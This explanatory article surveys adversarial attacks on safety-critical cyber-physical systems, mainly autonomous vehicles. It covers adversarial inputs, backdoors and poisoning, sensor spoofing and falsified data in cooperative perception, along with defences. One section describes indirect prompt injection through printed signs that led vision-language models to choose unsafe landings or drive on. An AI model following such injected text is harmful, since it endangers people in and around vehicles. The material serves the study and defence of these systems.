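# Adversarial attacks on interconnected safety-critical systems, and the defences they call for beyond redundancy and formal verification

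## What do the usual protections of a safety-critical system assume?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people, injure them or do serious physical damage. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems*, gives medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as the familiar cases. The boundary is a matter of degree. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, calls a domestic oven's temperature controller only safety-related and reserves "safety-critical" for systems such as the interlocking between railway signals and points. Many safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars and water plants, are now cyber-physical, meaning that they combine computers, networks and physical equipment so that software can sense and move things in the world. The computers and networks that run industrial plant and infrastructure are called operational technology, to distinguish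 them from office IT.

A growing number of cyber-physical systems contain learned components, which are trained on data instead of following written rules. One component may recognise road signs, while another may monitor readings from a tank and raise an alarm when they are abnormal. In an adversarial attack, the attacker manipulates the data a learned component receives so that it gives a wrong output and the machinery acts on it. The attacker does not need to break any hardware or alter any program.

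Engineers were protecting dangerous machinery long before anyone worried about adversarial attacks. They developed their methods to deal with accidents, and each method relies on an assumption that mostly holds for accidents.

### The four protections

Redundancy means having more than one of whatever must not fail. Thomas describes how safety engineering began in chemical plants and oil refineries, where pipes corroded and valves stuck, and designers tried to remove any part whose failure alone could cause an accident. If a boiler has three pressure channels, any one of which can shut it down, and each independently misses one dangerous rise in a thousand, all three miss the same rise only once in a billion. If shutdown instead requires a majority vote, two failures can defeat it, and the figure is about three in a million. Both figures depend on the channels failing independently. A common-cause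 failure, in which one cause defeats several redundant parts at once, can bring the rate back towards one in a thousand. Independence was a problem for software even without attackers. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ, but Thomas reports that an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson undermined the assumption that the versions fail independently.

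Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design or program meets its written specification. For a railway interlocking, the specification might require that two conflicting routes never show a clear signal at the same time, and the proof then covers every sequence of requests, including those no tester would have tried. Thomas rates this more highly than any other development method, though he adds that too few verified systems exist to show empirically whether he is right. The proof assumes that the specification is complete. If the specification takes the track sensors' reports as true, the proof gives no protection against a false report. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, say that an assurance argument is useful only within its intended context, which includes the faults and threats its makers had in mind.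 New kinds of autonomous system must also recognise things, such as pedestrians, that nobody has defined formally, and the report calls the lack of clear requirements for these systems a significant bottleneck for verification.

Configuration control allows only approved, recorded versions of software to run. This matters because test evidence for one version may not apply to another. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, for example, had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. By Thomas's rule of thumb, showing that with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure, all on the same version of the software. If the software changes, Thomas would discard that evidence unless someone can prove that the change cannot affect the failure rate. Configuration control assumes, however, that the approved version is sound.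 If that version contains a flaw, configuration control preserves it.

Human oversight is the oldest of the four. In the early process industries, people worked the valves and pumps by hand, guided by thermometers, pressure gauges and alarms. An operator does the same job today when they watch a tank's level gauge, perhaps on a screen in another building, and shut the inlet as the level nears the top. This protection assumes that the operator sees accurate information in time to act on it. Human oversight can also cause problems when nobody interferes. Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between an autonomous system and its operator may introduce additional failures with safety-critical consequences.

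### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Safety engineers separate random failures, which come from causes such as wear and corrosion, from systematic failures, which come from a design flaw and recur whenever the conditions that trigger it coincide. Software failures are systematic. Thomas thinks they still have a probability, because inputs reach the program at random and so the failures occur at random too. Some engineers conclude instead that software has no probability of failure, since a given bug is either triggered or not.

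That argument is good for accidents, but it relies on the inputs being random, and an attacker chooses the inputs. A bug that one input in a billion would trigger is a negligible risk until somebody looks for that input and sends it. Test results have the same weakness. One of Thomas's conditions for relying on a record of failure-free running is that future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, and an attacker has good reason to break that condition. He also judges that current standards treat the security threat to safety "inadequately, if at all".

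Redundant parts are no better protection in principle. Three sensors rarely wear out at the same time, but an attacker who knows there are three will look for something that affects all of them.

### How many tiny changes add up

Learned components make it easier to find a bad input than one might expect. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes how developers train such a component. A developer chooses an untrained model, a training method, a set of data and a target performance, then repeats the training until the model reaches the target. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and usually nobody can extract them afterwards, so an inspector has no line of code to check against a requirement.

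An adversarial input is data that an attacker has shaped so that a learned component gives a wrong output. The simplest explanation of why such inputs exist comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it needs only a linear model. Suppose a component multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = *w·x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

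It raises an alarm when the score is above zero. The attacker may change every input, but each by no more than a small amount *e*. To push the score down, the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the total shift is

*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|)

that is, *e* times the sum of the absolute weights.

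Suppose the inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a 100 by 100 image, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 100. If *e* is 0.02, which is about five steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, the shift is 0.02 × 100 = 2. An image that scored +1 now scores −1, and the alarm stays silent, although the average pixel contributed only 0.0002 to the change. Twice as many inputs, with weights of the same size, would double the shift without any single input changing more than before.

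Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel independently moves up or down by 0.02 with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel. With all weights at 0.01 in size, the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000, or 0.02. An attacker can produce a shift a hundred times larger with changes of the same size, so a component can pass every noise test its makers devise and still be vulnerable to attack.

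Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that this gap is general. For a classifier with *d* inputs, noise in a random direction has to be about √*d* times as large as the smallest well-aimed change to alter the answer. They proved this for linear classifiers and for others whose boundaries between answers do not bend too sharply. Their intermediate case is more worrying for engineers, because partial control of the inputs can be enough. An attacker confined to a random hundredth of the possible directions of change needs a disturbance only about ten times as large as the smallest well-aimed change.

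Experiments confirm the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% when they allowed each pixel to change by 0.25, which is much more than in the example above but leaves the digits readable to people. A more complex network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of such inputs wrong. Training the same kind of network on random noise barely helped. The error rate was 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another.

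The linear explanation may not extend to deep networks, which stack many layers of such sums with non-linear steps between them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks fail because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path from a normal image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction tends to cross, which contradicts the assumption of near-linear behaviour. The attacks still work on deep networks, but the sum above is exact only for a linear model and is a useful intuition for the others.

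### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

Research on these attacks is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) object to the widespread belief that the field began in 2014, and point to earlier work on spam filters and fake fingerprints. They also distinguish the robustness of a model, whose outputs stay correct under attack, from the safety of the whole system, which may avoid harm even when its model remains vulnerable.

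The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens during use, the attacker alters the input to a finished model. In a poisoning attack, which happens during training, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. A backdoor attack combines the two, because the attacker plants hidden behaviour during training and triggers it during use. In an example from Berghoff and colleagues, a poisoned model classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. The model classifies stop signs without the note correctly, so ordinary tests don't reveal the flaw, and the model may be approved and put into service with it.

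A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The attacker has full knowledge of the model in a white-box attack, and little or no knowledge of it in a black-box attack, where they can at most send the model inputs and observe its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Many cases fall between the two.

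Specialists disagree about how seriously to take white-box attacks. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, leave them out of their survey as less feasible in real installations. Vassilev and colleagues include them, chiefly to test against the worst case. Including them looks safer, because keeping a model secret gives only partial protection. An input made to fool one model tends to fool others too, a property called transferability, so an attacker can train a substitute, study it in full and try the results on the real target. In one trial by Goodfellow and colleagues, inputs made against one digit classifier produced an error rate of 40.9% on another.

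Real attackers may not use mathematical optimisation, however. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among them, and the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring instead.

### The ways in

An isolated machine offers an attacker few places to insert data. Connection adds more, and five of them matter most here.

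- Sensors take in whatever is in front of them, so an attacker may need no network access at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which black and white stickers on road signs were enough to defeat a sign classifier.
- Messages from other machines carry claims that the receiver often cannot check for itself. UNECE, the United Nations economic commission for Europe, attaches a list of threats to its vehicle cyber security rules, Regulation No. 155. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed amending that list to describe spoofed messages and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) records.
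- Plant telemetry is the stream of measurements that equipment sends to its controllers and monitors. Wang and colleagues imagine an attacker who alters the flow readings for a tank of sulphuric acid, so that the learned monitor finds nothing abnormal while the tank overflows. They add that many older plant devices lack strong security, and that operators are connecting them to office networks anyway.
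- Software updates reach many machines through a channel that those machines trust. According to Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars*, update procedures form one of the seven families of threat in the UNECE list, which runs to 69 attack vectors. For a learned component the danger starts further upstream, since Berghoff and colleagues warn that developers often build on data sets and pre-trained networks from outside, and either may arrive already tampered with.
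- Text becomes a way in once a language model reads it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A maintenance log could serve as well as a web page. The risk grows when the model can also act, for instance by running commands on a computer.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance for industrial operators from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries. The significant risks it lists for bringing AI into plants that run essential services include models that drift over time and ways around established safety processes, both of which can arise without an attacker.

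## How does a false input become a dangerous action?

In a self-driving car, a wrong output from a learned component must pass through several more pieces of software before it reaches the brakes or steering. Some of these stages exist partly to remove errors, and some can also make them worse. An attack becomes dangerous only if its error survives every stage.

### Following one error through a car

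The usual design for a self-driving car works in sequence. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. A learned detector draws a box around each object in each camera frame. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object, a predictor extends those paths a few seconds ahead, and a planner chooses what the car should do. A controller then turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking (actuation).

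Suppose an attacker has put a printed patch on the back of the car ahead, and the detector misses that car in one frame. This has no effect, because detectors also miss things in ordinary driving and designers make trackers tolerate gaps. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the recommended settings for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found an object in 6 consecutive frames, and it deletes an existing track only after 60 consecutive frames without the object. To erase the car ahead, the attacker must therefore make the detector miss it for two seconds without a break. If frames were independent, a patch that worked on 90% of them would succeed in about 1 of every 550 two-second stretches, and one that worked on 98% would succeed in only about 3 of every 10.

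The same tracker can also amplify a different kind of error. Jia and colleagues designed a patch that makes the detector draw the box slightly to one side of the car. The tracker accepts the shifted box as the same car and calculates a false sideways speed from the shift. By the time the detector recovers, the true box may be too far from the predicted path to match it. The tracker then treats the real car as a new object and omits it from its output for a fifth of a second, while the false track can keep drifting for two seconds.

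On recorded driving video, the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only tried to erase the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. Depending on the direction of the shift, a parked car can appear to pull out, which may cause an emergency stop, or the car ahead can appear to move out of the way.

Prediction can also enlarge an error. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, traces sensor attacks from stage to stage and gives the example of an attacker who uses laser pulses to make a LiDAR register a car that is not there. The planner brakes hard only for something close, and modern sensors make it difficult to fake an object within five metres. Faking a more distant car is easier. If the fake car moves, the tracker gives it a path, the predictor extends the path until it crosses the victim's,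 and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

The survey gives useful rules for when an error survives, though they are expert judgements rather than measurements. An error usually has to last for several frames to get through tracking. To cause braking or a collision, it has to be close to the vehicle or be forecast to come close. If the car combines several kinds of sensor, an error in one gets through only if that sensor dominates the combined result, although some attackers target two at once. The planner's response also depends on the scene, since a false obstacle matters only if it is in the car's planned path.

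Some errors enter later in the sequence and pass through fewer of these filters. A drone steadies itself with motion sensors, and its lowest-level controller may run 400 times a second. Sound at the right frequency can shake these sensors and make them report movement that is not happening, and the false reading reaches the motors without passing through any detector or tracker. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider these attacks hard to carry out in practice, because the sound source has to be close and precisely aimed.

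Because of all this filtering, testing the detector alone can be badly misleading. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published attacks that hide stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They filmed the doctored signs on a real road, measured how often four detectors found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a driving simulator. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions changed what it detected next.

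The best attack defeated its detector 71% of the time, but no simulated car crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour. The attacks worked at the wrong distances to prevent braking. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop. At 15 to 20 metres, the detector still recognised one doctored sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

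Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and how large the sign appears as the car approaches. They report that violations rose by around 70%, presumably meaning percentage points, since the earlier rate was zero. The rest of the car's software had protected the car from attacks designed without taking that software into account, but it largely failed against the redesigned ones.

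### An attacker who plans several steps ahead

Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) generalise this idea in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*. They describe the car as a state machine, a list of modes with rules for moving between them. Their simplified car can be accelerating, keeping its lane, passing, decelerating, parking or stopped. The attacker wants to bring it into a particular state, for instance to make it stop when it should not, and may need several steps to do so.

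The attacker knows the state machine but has only limited knowledge of the learned components, so no attack is certain to work. In state *s*, an attempt to force the action *a*† succeeds with probability α(*s*, *a*†). If it fails, the car does whatever it would have done anyway. The probability that the car moves from state *s* to state *s*′ is then

*T*(*s*, *a*†, *s*′) = α(*s*, *a*†) · **1**[*a*† leads to *s*′] + (1 − α(*s*, *a*†)) · Σₐ *P*(*a* | *s*) · **1**[*a* leads to *s*′]

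The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and *P*(*a* | *s*) is the attacker's estimate of how often an undisturbed car takes action *a* in state *s*. The car reaches *s*′ either because the attack works and the forced action leads there, or because the attack fails and the car goes there anyway. If an attempt to make the car decelerate works with probability 0.6, and the car would have decelerated by itself one time in ten, it decelerates with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64.

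With this formula the attacker's problem becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model for choosing a sequence of actions whose results are uncertain and depend only on the current state and action. The attacker receives a reward *R* of 1 in the target state and 0 elsewhere. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes an early success worth more than a late one. The usual way to solve such a problem is to give every state a value:

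*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + γ · max over *a*† of Σ *T*(*s*, *a*†, *s*′) · *V*(*s*′), summed over all *s*′

A state is valuable to the attacker if it is the target or if a good attack leads from it to other valuable states. The solution is a policy, which gives the best attack for each state. The best attack in one state can therefore depend on a weakness in another. For example, if the parking mode relies on GPS, a poorly protected GPS component can change the best attack during lane keeping, even if lane keeping does not use GPS.

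A small example shows why this matters to a defender. It ignores the car's unattacked transitions and allows the attacker one attempt at each step. The attacker can try to push the car from lane keeping into either decelerating or parking, with a 0.6 probability of success in either case. A second attack then stops the car with probability 0.2 if it is decelerating and 0.5 if it is parking. The route through decelerating therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the route through parking with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the attacker chooses the route through parking.

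If engineers harden the parking mode until the attack on it works only one time in ten, the parking route falls to 0.06, but the overall risk falls only to 0.12 because the attacker switches to decelerating. Once the parking attack's success rate is down to 0.2, reducing it further doesn't lower the overall risk unless the engineers also improve the deceleration route. Hardening lane keeping, which both routes share, would reduce both.

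If a failed attempt leaves the car in the same state, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed by any route, and hardening only delays the attack. In the example, hardening parking would raise the average number of steps the attacker needs from 3.7 to 6.7.

The result also depends on how the car is designed to drive. Choi and colleagues point out that a car tuned to be cautious will slow down for a single fake obstacle, whereas one tuned to keep moving may drive round it. To stop the second car, the attacker would have to fake something that blocks several lanes.

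The paper is work in progress, with no field tests. It treats each α as known and fixed, and it assumes that an attack either has the intended effect or none, though a real attack might cause a different action. One sentence also seems to be reversed, because it says the attacker favours the route with the smaller α, while in the formula a larger α makes a route more likely to succeed. The idea that attackers will switch routes does not depend on these details. However, using the model on a real car would require realistic values of α, and experiments have produced very different ones.

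### Printed instructions

Some newer designs leave part of the decision to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. An attacker can then use indirect prompt injection by printing instructions on a sign that the vehicle's camera will see. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL 2.5. The attacker in the paper cannot tamper with the vehicle or its software, but can send the model test images and knows its task and its operators' instructions. An automated search looks for wording and colours that work across many views of a scene.

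In the drone test, the model had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, and the sign stood on the crowded roof. The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that queries a vision-language model about pictures from a car's cameras before choosing an action. For a physical test, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them from a small robot car with another robot blocking its way. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

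| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, images used to design the sign | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Drone landing, new images | 71.4% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM, images used to design the sign | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| DriveLM, new images | 81.9% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The paper's introduction gives 68.1% for drone landing, which does not match its results table. Even with no sign present, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer in 17.4% of the robot-car images, compared with 4.3% for GPT-4o, so the sign's effect on InternVL is smaller than the table suggests.

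Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a closed-loop simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a sign was placed on the debris-covered roof, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though its height, the viewing angle and the lighting changed throughout the approach. A filter that removes brief errors does not help, because the sign stays in view across many frames.

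Unlike adversarial inputs that add up many tiny changes, these attacks depend most on the meaning of the words. In the drone test with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase succeeded 6.3% of the time even with optimised colours, compared with 25.5% for well-chosen phrases in plain colours and 72.8% for the full method. A conventional adversarial patch covering 5.5% of the image fooled a different vision-language model only 10% of the time.

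In one robot-car test, GPT-4o mentioned the robot in front and a possible collision in its explanation, but recommended driving on because a sign suggested it was safe. Better detection would not have prevented this wrong decision, because the model had already detected the robot. Designers also cannot have the model ignore all text, since a car may need to obey a sign held up by a road worker.

The results show that a printed sign can be enough to cause a dangerous action when nothing checks the model's answer. They don't predict how cars on the road would behave, however. Both models date from 2024, and neither had special training for driving. The study used just over a hundred images and, except in the simulated landings, scored the models' commands without the rest of a car's software, which could catch a bad one.

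### Stripes and stereo cameras

A pair of cameras can measure distance in the same way as a pair of eyes. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the left and right images, and a distant one in almost the same position. The distance is

*Z* = *f* × *B* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *d* is the shift between the two images in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, a surface 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels.

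The software finds the shift by matching each point in one image with the same point in the other. Repeated patterns make the match ambiguous. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a stripe in the left image matches equally well at shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels, which correspond to distances of 20, 10 and 6.7 metres. The software may choose the wrong match and place the surface too far away or too near.

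*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind measured part of that vehicle as closer than it was, which was enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team, led by Sara Rampazzi with partners at two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A small pattern in the right place can be enough, and ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

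It is too early to say how reliable the attack is, because the university's account gives no success rates and the team is not due to present the paper until November 2026. *DepthVanish* (2025), another study of stereo cameras, gives some reason for caution. It found that simply repeating a pattern within a patch had almost no effect, and it reports an estimated distance of 7.1 metres for a patch that was 7 metres away. Some software evidently still picks the right match when the pattern makes it ambiguous.

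If a vehicle judges an object to be nearer than it is, it may brake needlessly and be hit from behind. Missing the object altogether is worse. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that blends an object into its background. In a complete driving system, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

An attacker with access to the camera may be able to falsify its depth readings by scratching a lens instead of using a pattern. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. In the affected part of the image, the camera measured a surface as about 2 metres away when it was 21 metres away. The clean lens did not correct the error because the camera needs both images for each depth measurement.

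### Tests on commercial cars

For years, researchers have claimed successful attacks on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. A test of one car is weak evidence about others, and a broader test had much less alarming results.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide stop signs or speed-limit signs, developed each one on two publicly available detectors, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an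 average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

The other two combinations worked in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, and neither attack had looked especially promising. One had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, while the attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. With so few runs these rates are rough, but they are a problem for the state-machine model. The same attack can have an α near one on one car and near zero on another, and the attacker could not have predicted which from published results.

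Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A car with such a memory needs to detect a sign only once, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must prevent every detection.

An attack that has a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each of ten independent opportunities to detect it hides the sign all ten times only about 35% of the time. When the researchers recalculated earlier results to allow for memory, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

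However, memory does not explain the results on the cars themselves very well, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that two attacks fooled had it. Something else must have mattered, probably the differences between the manufacturers' detectors and the public ones the researchers used to develop the attacks.

Memory also helps an attacker who wants the car to register a sign that does not exist. If a fake sign has a 10% chance of working at each of ten opportunities, it will succeed at least once about 65% of the time, and the car will then remember it. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, so the 6.67% figure does not cover fake signs. They also drove at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine, and they judged success by the sign shown on the car's display, not by how the car drove.

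Researchers carried out all of these attacks, mostly in simulators, on recorded images or at test sites. Their work documents no malicious attack on the perception of a vehicle in ordinary service, but it does not rule one out. Such an attack would be hard to recognise. The University of Florida team says a fence can produce the same false distance as an attacker's pattern, so an investigator looking at a car that braked for no apparent reason would have little cause to suspect an attack.

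## What happens when vehicles trust each other's sensor data?

A car's sensors cannot see through a parked lorry or round the corner of a building. In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share sensor data so that each can detect more than it could alone. A car waiting to turn across traffic could detect an oncoming vehicle hidden behind a bus using data from another car with a clear view of it. But sharing also lets attackers send false data from their own vehicle, without having to place anything in front of the victim's sensors.

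### What the vehicles share

Systems differ in how much processing each vehicle does before it sends data. In early fusion, vehicles send raw data, usually LiDAR point clouds, and the receiver merges them with its own before running its detector. This keeps the most information, but *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) considers the bandwidth it needs impractically high. In late fusion, each vehicle runs its own detector and sends only its detections, a list of boxes around objects.

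Intermediate fusion is a compromise, and most research uses it. Each vehicle runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the result, called a feature map. This is a grid over the surrounding ground, with a set of numbers for each cell. The receiver combines the grids and runs the remaining layers to find objects.

The message standards, by contrast, are for late fusion. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two formats for sharing detected objects, one from the American engineering body SAE International (2022) and one from the European standards body ETSI (2023). Actual use is harder to establish. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) mentions road trials in Germany, France, the United States and Japan, and data sets collected by Ford and Baidu. This evidence from 2023 does not show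 that any car on sale brakes because of another vehicle's feature map. The attack studies below all used research software, with simulated traffic or recorded data.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

Standards for vehicle communication already include digital signatures, which let the receiver confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, and encryption, which stops outsiders from reading it. Neither shows that the contents are true. In these studies, the attacker controls a vehicle that is a legitimate member of the network and falsifies the data before the vehicle signs it with its own valid key.

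Secure hardware could go further by confirming that approved software had processed the sensor data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues object that such hardware is difficult to deploy and has weaknesses of its own, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao add that the checks take too long for real-time use. It also would not stop attacks on the sensors, since false data from a camera would still pass the check if approved software had processed it.

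Signatures are still necessary because without them an attacker could rewrite honest vehicles' messages, and receivers could not track which senders had been reliable.

### Cars that are not there and cars that vanish

Zhang, Jin and colleagues showed that one dishonest vehicle could add a fake car to the victim's view at a chosen place, or erase a real one. When vehicles share raw data, the attacker calculates where the beams of their own LiDAR would have landed on the fake car and edits the point cloud to match. The edited point cloud is consistent with the laws of optics, so checks based on sensor physics can detect little wrong with it.

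Erasing a car is harder, because honest vehicles still send points that show it. Replacing the car's points with bare road worked only 5% of the time. The attack succeeded when it covered the real car with false points in a shape that the detector does not classify as a vehicle. When vehicles share feature maps instead of points, the attacker uses their own copy of the model to calculate which numbers to change near the target.

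Any such attack has to keep up with traffic. A LiDAR completes a scan about every tenth of a second, so the researchers prepared each falsification from the previous scan. On simulated traffic, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| What vehicles share | Fake car added | Real car erased |
|---|---|---|
| Raw point clouds | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

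The paper's introduction mentions 211 scenarios, but its evaluation describes 300 for each kind of attack. The test for a fake car was generous, counting any overlap between the detected box and the intended place as success.

The last row matters most for the published standards. Anyone can add a car to a list of detections, but leaving one off achieves almost nothing if an honest vehicle still reports it. If no other vehicle can see the omitted car, the receiver is no worse off than it would be driving alone, provided it does not treat the lack of a report as evidence that the road is empty.

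For a more realistic test, the researchers drove three instrumented cars at a test track in Michigan and recorded eight scenarios. They then added the attacks to the recordings and replayed them through Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scenario, a car was turning right on a green light. A fake vehicle appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. In another, the attack erased an approaching car as the victim merged into that car's lane. The approaching car became visible again only in the last five of 50 frames, and Apollo reported a collision.

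In the team's defence, each vehicle maps the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown, and sends this map of about 10 kilobytes to the others. The receiver merges the maps, always keeping its own data where they conflict, and compares the result with the objects it has detected. A detected car on free ground is probably fake, and an occupied patch of road with no detected object suggests that a real object is missing from the detections. In the merging scenario, this check raised a warning 2.1 seconds before the potential collision.

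According to the abstract, the defence detects 91.5% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless cases (the false-positive rate). In the results table, detection is lower, at 81% to 84% for the individual attacks, and false-positive rates range from 2.0% to 5.6%. For pedestrians, who occupy less ground, the false-positive rate was about 14%.

Timing matters too. When the researchers delayed some of the scans by a tenth of a second and kept false positives below 5%, the maps revealed about 60% of false objects and 40% of missing ones, whether attacks or the detector's ordinary mistakes had caused them.

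The maps also help only in places that at least one honest vehicle can see. In the simulated traffic, which had three to five connected vehicles, maps from honest vehicles covered 99.9% of the ground within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres.

### Judging the sender

Other defences try to identify the dishonest vehicle and ignore or discount what it sends. ROBOSAC picks a random group of collaborators, combines their data with the car's own, and accepts the group if the result agrees with what the car detects by itself. MADE applies statistical tests to each collaborator separately. LUCIA measures how far each vehicle's feature map differs from the others and gives the outliers less weight.

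All three become less reliable as the number of attackers grows. Suppose a car has six collaborators and ROBOSAC tries them in pairs. If one of the six is dishonest, 10 of the 15 possible pairs contain no attacker, and a few attempts will find one of them. If four are dishonest, only one pair contains no attacker, and ten random attempts find it about half the time (1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50).

Distance-based scores can fail sooner. Imagine that each feature map is a single number, that honest vehicles send 0 and attackers send 1, and that a vehicle's suspicion score is its average distance from the others:

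- With three honest vehicles and one attacker, the attacker scores 1 and each honest vehicle scores 1/3.
- With two of each, everyone scores 2/3, and the score says nothing.
- With two honest vehicles and three attackers, the honest ones score 3/4 and the attackers 1/2, so the defence suppresses the wrong side.

In *GLST*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated traffic with an attack called Pretend Benign, which puts false data mainly where the victim's own view is poor. Without an attack, the system had an average precision of 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the score falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. They propose a defence, also called GLST, that combines overall distance with two other comparisons, one confined to important parts of the scene and one based on the spatial pattern in the receiving car's own data.

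| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but gave almost no protection against two. With three attackers, the car would have done slightly better with no defence. ROBOSAC's poor score against a single attacker is odd, and the paper does not explain it.

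Although the paper discusses collusion, each of its attackers calculated its falsification independently. The false maps were apparently similar enough to support one another because the attackers used the same method and had the same aim. Coordinated attackers could well do more damage, so GLST's scores may be optimistic.

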